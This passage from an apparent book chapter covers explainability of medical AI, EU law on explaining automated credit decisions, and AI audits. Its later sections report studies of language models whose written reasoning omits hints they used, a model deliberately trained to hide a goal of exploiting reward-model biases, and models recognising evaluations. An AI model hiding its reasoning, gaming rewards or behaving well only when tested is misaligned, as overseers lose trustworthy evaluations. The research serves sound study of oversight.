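The team trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One useful cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network didn't need it. The team divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

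To check whether networks exploit such cues, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the share of cases from each hospital differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
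| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the internal test and the worse it did in Indiana. Someone choosing among these networks by internal accuracy would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

The hospital is a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Such cues also occur within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network could identify perfectly which of the two an image came from, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8% in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal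 only when they looked through the images by hand.

Other shortcuts are found at every hospital. Many X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could pass tests at any hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

The Indiana results are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals. Even so, at a threshold meant to catch 95% of cases, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared only 23% of the Indiana X-rays without pneumonia. About 1.3% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 1.0% of all the Indiana X-rays.

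### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt typical examples to find out how the networks did this, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

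Networks could learn shortcuts from the usual training data. The COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays collected from journal articles and websites, and the others were 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, in which they expected fewer such differences. They report that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

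The team also considered less troubling explanations for the gap. Simpler models did no better on X-rays from new hospitals, so the size of the network was not the cause. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the two datasets might have defined COVID-19 differently, since journals tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

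Saliency maps then suggested what the networks were using. Some were bright over the lungs. Others were bright over the left-right markers, over arrows that journals had printed on the images, or in the corners of the picture. To test the suggestion, the researchers copied the marker from a COVID-19 image onto an image from a patient without the disease. The network's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from about one in a million to about one half:

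$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z=-13.86 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.000001, \qquad z=-0.01 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.50$$

The team swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, which generally changed the output far less. Putting the other marker on the COVID-19 image lowered the predicted probability of COVID-19 only from nearly 100% to about 99%. The marker was therefore a strong cue, but the network also used others.

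The detectors may have relied partly on genuine signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to redraw images without COVID-19 so that they looked like images with it. The network altered the markers and the edges of the picture, but it also made the lungs cloudier, which is a genuine sign of the disease. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from such signs.

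They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about equally well in both datasets. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a network that partly detects sex will seem to detect the disease at both. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* reports 93% accuracy on a second, independent collection of X-rays and infers that the model is of practical use. This is better evidence than a test on the first collection would have been, but because the two collections could share shortcuts, it can't show that the network is responding to pneumonia.

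### How a saliency map is computed

The simplest maps for X-ray classifiers use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. *CheXpedition* (2020), which tested chest X-ray networks in conditions closer to a clinic, describes the steps:

1. Take the last layer's feature maps. In a network like that of Zech and colleagues, each is a grid of 7 by 7 numbers.
2. Multiply each feature map by the weight that connects it to the disease in question, and combine the results cell by cell.
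3. Scale the combined grid by the predicted probability, so that confident predictions look brighter.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and lay it on top in colour.

Up to a constant factor, and before scaling, the brightness of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A_{k,ij}$$

where $A_{k,ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ in that cell and $w_k$ is its weight. Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, works for more kinds of network. It sets $w_k$ to the average rate at which the disease score changes when the activations in feature map $k$ change, and it keeps only positive totals. The smooth colours come from the enlargement. If the X-ray shows 35 centimetres of the body, each of the 49 cells covers a square of about 5 centimetres, so the map cannot outline anything small.

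DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which gives each pixel $i$ its own value:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $x'$ is a comparison image drawn at random (in their study, from X-rays without COVID-19), and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in different proportions, measures how sensitive the score is to pixel $i$ in each blend, and multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's difference between the two images.

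Saliency methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Suppose a score is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the image has $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$, and both pixels average 1 in the comparison images. A sensitivity map gives the pixels 2 and 3, so the second looks more important. Expected Gradients gives them $2 \times (4-1) = 6$ and $3 \times (1-1) = 0$, so only the first matters. The sensitivity map measures how the score would change if the pixels changed slightly, while Expected Gradients measures what makes this image's score differ from the average. A doctor looking at a coloured overlay usually cannot tell which of these it shows.

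### Checking the maps

A map can also look sensible and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, describes two checks for this. One compares a network's maps before and after its trained weights are replaced with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. The other compares the network's maps with those of a second network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains that if a map hardly changes in the first check, it cannot help anyone find faults in the network.

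Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, failed to respond when the network's weights were replaced with random ones. Their maps looked much like drawings of the edges in a picture, which a program can find without any training. A doctor who saw the outline of a lung in such a map could easily think that the network had recognised it. Guided backpropagation alters the gradients as it passes them back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that don't alter the gradients did respond to random weights.

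Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the network uses signs of disease, since an accurate map of a network that relies on markers would also pass.

Other researchers compare the maps with experts' markings. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located findings less accurately than the radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts a hit when the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map falls inside the area experts outlined. On 520 findings, the hit rate was 57.5% for a DenseNet-121 (the convolutional design that Zech and colleagues used), 38.1% for a vision transformer, and 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the most representative point.

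The hit rate depended heavily on the finding and the hospital. For enlarged hearts at the NIH, the DenseNet's maps were right 96.4% of the time, but the heart is large and in nearly the same place in every X-ray, so a map that always peaked there would also do well. Across all the outlined findings, the maps' hit rate was 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% at two hospitals in Vietnam.

When the DenseNet had flagged a finding at Stanford, its hit rate rose to 68.7%, as expected if correct flags often depend on the diseased area. But the transformer's rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. The transformer may have relied on something else, or Grad-CAM may just explain transformers badly. The comparison with radiologists can't distinguish these explanations because it tests the network and the saliency method together.

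A map can also cover the right area and much else. *SHAMSUL* (2023) measured overlap as the area that the map and the expert's outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. In one X-ray with a cloudy lung, the map covered the expert's region, but the overlap was 0.35. If the map contained the whole region, it was nearly three times as large as the region ($1/0.35 \approx 2.9$).

### The right region and the wrong reason

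If a saliency map passes every check and is bright exactly where a radiologist sees pneumonia, the doctor is inclined to say that the network found the pneumonia. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* makes this inference in its captions, which present Grad-CAM images as showing that the model is "paying attention to relevant locations of the image".

Each cell's brightness in the map is a weighted sum over many feature maps, so it doesn't show which of them contributed. Suppose one feature map responds to cloudy lung tissue and another to chest tubes. A brightness of 3 could come from the first, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, or from the second, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 3. If the tube runs through the diseased part of the lung, the final map looks the same in both cases.

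Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray could identify the hospital, probably because hospitals take and process images in subtly different ways. If a network used those differences within the lungs, its heat map would highlight the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes what may be an example. Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs in X-rays before classifying them and found that the heat maps matched areas radiologists consider important for COVID-19, but their experiments still showed signs of bias from the dataset.

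Agreement with a radiologist's gaze has the same weakness. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as other radiologists' gaze did. But two people can look at the same part of a lung for different reasons, and the comparison did not distinguish between diseases.

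*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to describe the mistake by dividing an explanation into evidence, which comes from the model, and an interpretation, which a person adds. The coloured grid is evidence, and "the network saw fluid in the lower lobe" is an interpretation of it that needs a separate test, such as editing the fluid out of the image and running the network again.

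### What clinicians do with a heat map

*Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review, expresses the common hope that interpretable systems will let doctors spot biased recommendations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and showed them descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

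Each participant saw two cases without a model, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps.

| What participants saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
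| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a slight harm. But even a 7.2-point improvement would be much smaller than the 11.3-point drop in accuracy that the biased models caused.

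These maps reflected the models' biases. In the pneumonia example, they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The university also shows a patient without pneumonia whose map highlighted an area outside the lungs. Some participants still diagnosed the patient with pneumonia. Another model linked heart failure to being overweight, and its maps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). To recognise the fault and discount the score, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and guess which property of it the model used. A doctor who knows that obesity raises the risk of heart failure might find a map that highlights body fat reassuring.

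The participants were answering a survey. In a real ward they could have examined the patient or called a radiologist, though they might also have been busier. Still, the result fits earlier research. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites work in which experts rated a model's advice as poorer but made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong. It also cites work in which explanations sometimes made mistakes harder to notice.

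*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment with a control that would improve many similar studies. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the model's dose, and finally saw an explanation listing how much each fact about the patient contributed to the model's dose. For ten cases, the researchers made the explanation false by shuffling the contributions among the facts, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians become as confident after a shuffled explanation as after a real one, their confidence comes from having an explanation, whether or not it is true.

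Developers can also explain a prediction by showing similar past cases. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) note that images a network treats as similar often look different to people. A developer could choose more convincing examples with a second network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity. But those examples would have no connection to how the first network reached its answer, so the team calls this persuasion rather than justification. They instead train one network both to classify images and to imitate human judgements of similarity. With its examples, people without medical training recognised pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy, clearly better than with examples from an ordinary classifier. The participants did not see the network's prediction, so the examples helped them judge for themselves.

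### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in sentences. Given a patient's notes, it might answer "pneumonia" and cite a fever, crackling sounds in the chest and a cloudy area on the X-ray. This is more like a colleague's explanation than a heat map is, because it names the signs. But the model could have written this explanation because doctors usually justify the diagnosis that way, even if something else in the notes determined its answer.

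Rizzo and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Language models learn from a great deal of medical writing, so their explanations are likely to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

One way to test whether a model's explanations are faithful is to add something that should not affect its answer and see whether the answer changes. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* did the first half of such a test, giving six language models 1,273 questions based on the American medical licensing exam. Turning the questions into ordinary conversations changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but all six models became markedly less accurate when the simulated patients made biased statements about their condition. Completing the test would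 require reading the explanations for the changed answers. If a patient's remark that "it's probably just stress" changed the diagnosis, but the model's stated reasons include only symptoms, those reasons are not faithful.

Researchers have run complete tests on general questions. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models trained to reason at length questions that contained hints to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were not clinical, so these rates are weak evidence about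 a medical system in 2026. The studies do show that developers can measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, and that they can't judge this from how fluent the reasoning is.

A second test removes a finding that the model gave as a reason. If the model cites the crackling sounds, a researcher can delete them from the notes and ask again. A different answer suggests that the sounds mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the fever and the X-ray may have been enough without them, as they might be for a doctor.

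Reasons that don't reflect how the model reached its answer can still be useful, because the doctor can check them herself, by listening for crackles or examining a mole's border. The greater danger is that the model leaves something out. A paragraph that lists three signs of pneumonia but omits the swollen ankles that suggest heart failure can lead her to the wrong diagnosis even if every sentence in it is accurate.

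### Explanations for doctors and for developers

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. A heat map shows where the model found something important, but the doctor has to decide what it was, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her co-authors prefer thorough testing, both at the hospital that supplied the data and elsewhere, an approach close to the reliability route to justification. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that explanations report correlations, which clinicians may mistake for causes.

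One argument for explaining models' predictions is that explanations have exposed faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that a patient would soon die. Staff call a priest when they expect a patient to die, so the prediction would fail if the hospital changed that practice. DeGrave and colleagues think explainable AI should be required before a model is used in a clinic, partly because testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts.

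Both sides can be right, because a developer can do much more with an explanation than a doctor can. DeGrave and colleagues had thousands of X-rays. They noticed that many maps were bright over the markers, so they swapped the markers and measured the result. A doctor has one patient and one map, and cannot edit the image and rerun the network. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* similarly recommends comparing, across many cases, the inputs that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to errors.

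Saliency maps also work poorly for some shortcuts, and developers have other tools. If the COVID-19 images in a dataset are slightly sharper than the others, no part of the picture will stand out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* builds networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though those three could still contain shortcuts that the networks weren't built to detect.

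Better data would remove many shortcuts before training. In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek said that every hospital in a study should contribute images both with and without the disease. The hospital an image came from would then be much less useful for predicting its label.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

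Suppose an 84-year-old woman arrives short of breath because of heart failure. A model that partly detects age gives her a high pneumonia score, and its heatmap is bright over her ribs and shoulders. The doctor prescribes antibiotics, and the heart failure goes untreated for two days.

The doctor is responsible for what she could have found out. She could have looked for swollen legs, read the patient's history and ordered blood tests, and she should have done so even with the score. But she had no way of knowing that the training data linked old age to pneumonia. The map contained a clue, but many clinicians in the experiment missed similar ones. Blaming her for misreading the map would make her responsible for a check that clinicians are known to perform badly.

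Seniority can also affect whether clinicians question a system's output. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health professionals worried about systems that are wrong but appear certain. A consultant surgeon said that junior doctors' mistakes are usually easy to detect, for instance from the uncertainty in their voices, but that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a machine that appears certain. A hospital that expects junior staff to overrule the software has to make it safe for them to do so.

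The hospital also chose the product and can test it on its own patients, which the vendor's figures can't replace. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes medical record systems. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63, whereas the vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital knows which scanners it owns, which the developer may not, so it could have compared the pneumonia model's errors between departments with different scanners. It could also have compared errors among patients over and under 80.

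Of the three, only the developer can normally examine the training data, edit images on a large scale and retrain the network. It also wrote the claim that the model detects pneumonia. If it showed only that the scores agreed with radiologists' reports at two hospitals, it is responsible for the difference between that result and the claim. Supplying a heat map doesn't pass this responsibility on to the doctor. American regulators have asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic, but clinicians can catch a fault only if they can recognise it in what they see.

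When all three have fallen short, each can blame the others, so it helps to have a record of who knew what. The insulin experiment suggests a simple one, the doctor's own diagnosis, written down before she sees the score. A reviewer can then tell whether the model changed her mind. In the case of the woman with heart failure, if the doctor had written "heart failure" at first and "pneumonia" ten minutes later, reviewers would look to the model and the people who supplied it. If she had written "pneumonia" at first, they would start with her examination.

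## Overstated claims in law, audits and the release of AI systems

A bank may refuse a loan because of a credit score calculated by another company, and neither company may have looked at the applicant's circumstances. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled on who owes the applicant an explanation and what that explanation must contain.

### Two refusals

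The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

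This mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, would not apply to SCHUFA if it had made no decision. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent.

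The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had made no decision. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played that role in OQ's case, whether an exception covered credit scoring, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for that exception.

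When a bank's employees sign every refusal based on a model's score, their signatures add no reasons for the decision. The bank is still following the score automatically, as a clinic does when it books a biopsy for every high score.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and it sent her a score. The Vienna court handling her case noticed that this score showed very good credit, whereas the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she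 couldn't afford €10 a month.

CK had received an explanation that was easy to understand but apparently had little to do with the refusal. The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. This is a legal version of premise 4 in the justifying argument, that the explanation describes the model correctly. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

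These requirements exist because the GDPR also entitles people to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding what led to it.

CK has a right to a faithful explanation, but she may need a court to find out whether she has received one. The Vienna court's expert thought that she should receive the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require all of this. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

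### What a refused applicant can contest

Suppose a credit agency estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and a bank refuses anyone below 0.85. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model use only the number of years $a$ that someone has lived at their address and the number of unpaid debts $c$ on their file:

$$z = 2.0 + 0.1a - 1.2c, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Anna has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid debt on file, so $z = 1.0$ and her score is about 0.73. After refusing her, the bank could tell her any of the following:

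- Her score was 0.73, and the bank requires 0.85.
- Without the unpaid debt, her score would have been 0.90 and the bank would have accepted her.
- The model found her unreliable.

Anna would find it hard to contest the score alone. According to the CJEU, SCHUFA's method assumes that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics have behaved. A score of 0.73 therefore means that about 73 in 100 people with records like hers repay. The score could be correct even if Anna repays every loan she takes out. An authority with thousands of records could check whether 73% of people with this score repay, but Anna has only her own record.

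She can contest the statement about the debt. If she paid it last year, she can send the receipt, and the agency has to correct the file and recalculate the score. If the debt is real, she at least knows what to settle before reapplying. The statement doesn't describe the model's internal states, so it would work equally well for a deep network, which the agency can run twice with one entry changed. It is faithful as long as the agency reruns the version of the model that produced the refusal, with the same data, and CK's case shows why someone may need to check that.

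But a true statement of this kind can also be useless. If Anna had lived at her address for ten years instead of two, her score would have been 0.86, and the bank would have accepted her despite the debt. She can't do anything about that, and a company that wanted fewer complaints could tell her about her address and leave out the debt. The CJEU offers some protection against this by requiring that people be able to understand which of their personal data a company used. Knowing about the address also lets Anna object in a different way. If she moved recently for a better job, she can argue that a lender should not count this against her, since a true statement about how the model scored her doesn't show that this was a good way to judge her.

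The claim that the model found her unreliable is the worst of the three for Anna, because it attributes a trait to her and suggests that something examined her and discovered it. The formula has a term for debts on file but none for reliability, and a debt can result from a hospital stay or a letter sent to an old address. A deep network trained on thousands of facts might have an internal state that tracks something like reliability, but the bank would need the probes and interventions described earlier to show that it did and that the state affected Anna's score. Without that evidence, Anna has no specific claim to rebut. If she produces twenty years of rent receipts, the bank can reply that the model has already taken everything into account, although it never received the receipts.

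If the bank believes that Anna is unreliable, an employee can read her file, consider the receipts and defend that judgement. Otherwise, the bank should tell Anna her score and what changed it.

### What Article 86 adds

The GDPR rulings concern decisions that a machine in effect makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers decisions a person makes using an AI system's output, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies. Under the *EU AI Act*, someone can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person asking must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

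So the duty falls on Anna's bank, whereas the GDPR duty in the SCHUFA case fell on the scoring agency. This makes sense because the bank can say how much weight its staff gave the score and what else they considered, even if it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to say what the model's internal states represent.

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes systems that score people's creditworthiness (but not those that detect financial fraud) and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient might therefore have a right to an explanation if a public authority used software to refuse them a place in a care programme. A mole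 classifier sold as a medical device falls under a different annex, so Article 86 does not give that right to the patient with the suspicious mole.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the AI Act's main requirements for the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The amendments that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. COBALT, a law firm, lists the assessment of creditworthiness among the postponed uses. But the postponement covers parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still stands, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out.

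Another amended provision, Article 111, may take away much of Article 86's effect. It covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III requirements begin to apply. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the Act applies to the operators of those systems only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. A literal reading extends this limit to the whole Act, including Article 86. On that reading, a private bank that has used the same scoring system since 2025 would owe Anna no explanation under Article 86 today, and might never owe her one if it made no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A court could read the provisions more generously, since the legislators postponed Chapter III but not Article 86.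 Until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint about a score that in practice decides the outcome.

### Independent audits

Anna can't run the agency's model on other people's files, and the bank may not be able to either, but an independent auditor could. *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes such audits for highly automated systems in general, from medical diagnostics to self-driving vehicles. It argues that published principles for AI are too costly to put into practice and too hard to enforce, and that outside audits are a more practical way to make developers answer for their systems. Under the proposal, organisations would assess risks before using a system, keep an audit trail of its operation, and show that it meets the legal requirements wherever they use it.

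An audit trail would have helped CK. If Dun & Bradstreet had kept a record of the data, the model version and the profile it sent to the phone company, an auditor could have compared that record with the explanation CK received. The auditor wouldn't have needed a theory of what the model represents. But the comparison wouldn't have shown whether the profile measured her ability to pay well, which is why the proposal includes an assessment made in advance.

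The access a developer grants limits what else auditors can check. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

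An auditor with black-box access to the credit model could submit pairs of invented applicants who differ in one entry. With records of who repaid, the auditor could also compare scores with outcomes for different groups. Both tests could miss a bad proxy label. Researchers found the fault in the health score that predicted cost because they also had the training label and data on the patients' health. Documentation is often more useful than internal states for checking premise 1, and it is much easier to read.

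Auditors need internal access to test claims about internal states. Suppose the agency says that its network doesn't use applicants' ethnicity. Ethnicity is not among the inputs, but postcodes and shopping habits may reveal it. To check the agency's claim, an auditor needs to use a probe and an intervention. An auditor with only black-box access could still find that one group received lower scores, which may be all that a court needs.

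Tests of behaviour also say little about rare failures. If a system fails in a share $q$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million decisions. Even this estimate assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that the system treats both the same way.

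*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which auditors had different levels of access to a model. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the experiment can't show how much the internal states contributed. The researchers also used only one model, and they had introduced its fault on purpose. But the result is good evidence that an auditor with only black-box access can miss something that auditors with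 more access find.

By late 2026, European law had adopted only part of what Falco and colleagues wanted. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, order companies to explain their systems and give access to them. It also lets the office appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, these powers cover AI systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. They exclude medical devices and will rarely cover credit scores, since scoring agencies don't normally build their models on general-purpose ones. The AI Office "may" appoint auditors but doesn't have to, so a company can release a product without one examining it.

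Under the Act, providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance. They must also keep technical documentation. Osborne Clarke reproduces the list of required contents, which includes what the system is designed to optimise for, where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how accurate the system is for the groups it will be used on. An authority could use these entries to check the label and the test results. The list doesn't include evidence about what internal states represent, so a provider that advertises a model as detecting unreliability could complete the documentation without supporting that claim.

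### When a model recognises a test

Companies that develop general-purpose language models decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, and they publish many of their reasons in a document called a system card. Much of the card describes how the model behaves in tests. Researchers put the model in situations where it could deceive a user or sabotage a task, and count how often it does. The results may not predict how the model behaves after release if it can distinguish tests from real use.

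Even fairly old models could often tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Google has since replaced that model, and newer ones may well do better.

To see how this distorts a result, let $s$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $r_t$ its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test, and $r_d$ its rate when it doesn't. Researchers observe

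$$r_{\text{obs}} = s\,r_t + (1-s)\,r_d$$

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, an observed misbehaviour rate of 1% means that it misbehaves in 5% of the rest. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, the rate is 1% in both recognised and unrecognised tests. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by counting bad behaviour, because they don't know which tests the model recognised. They can search the model's output for remarks about being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. This is the main reason developers have begun to cite internal states.

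### Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card

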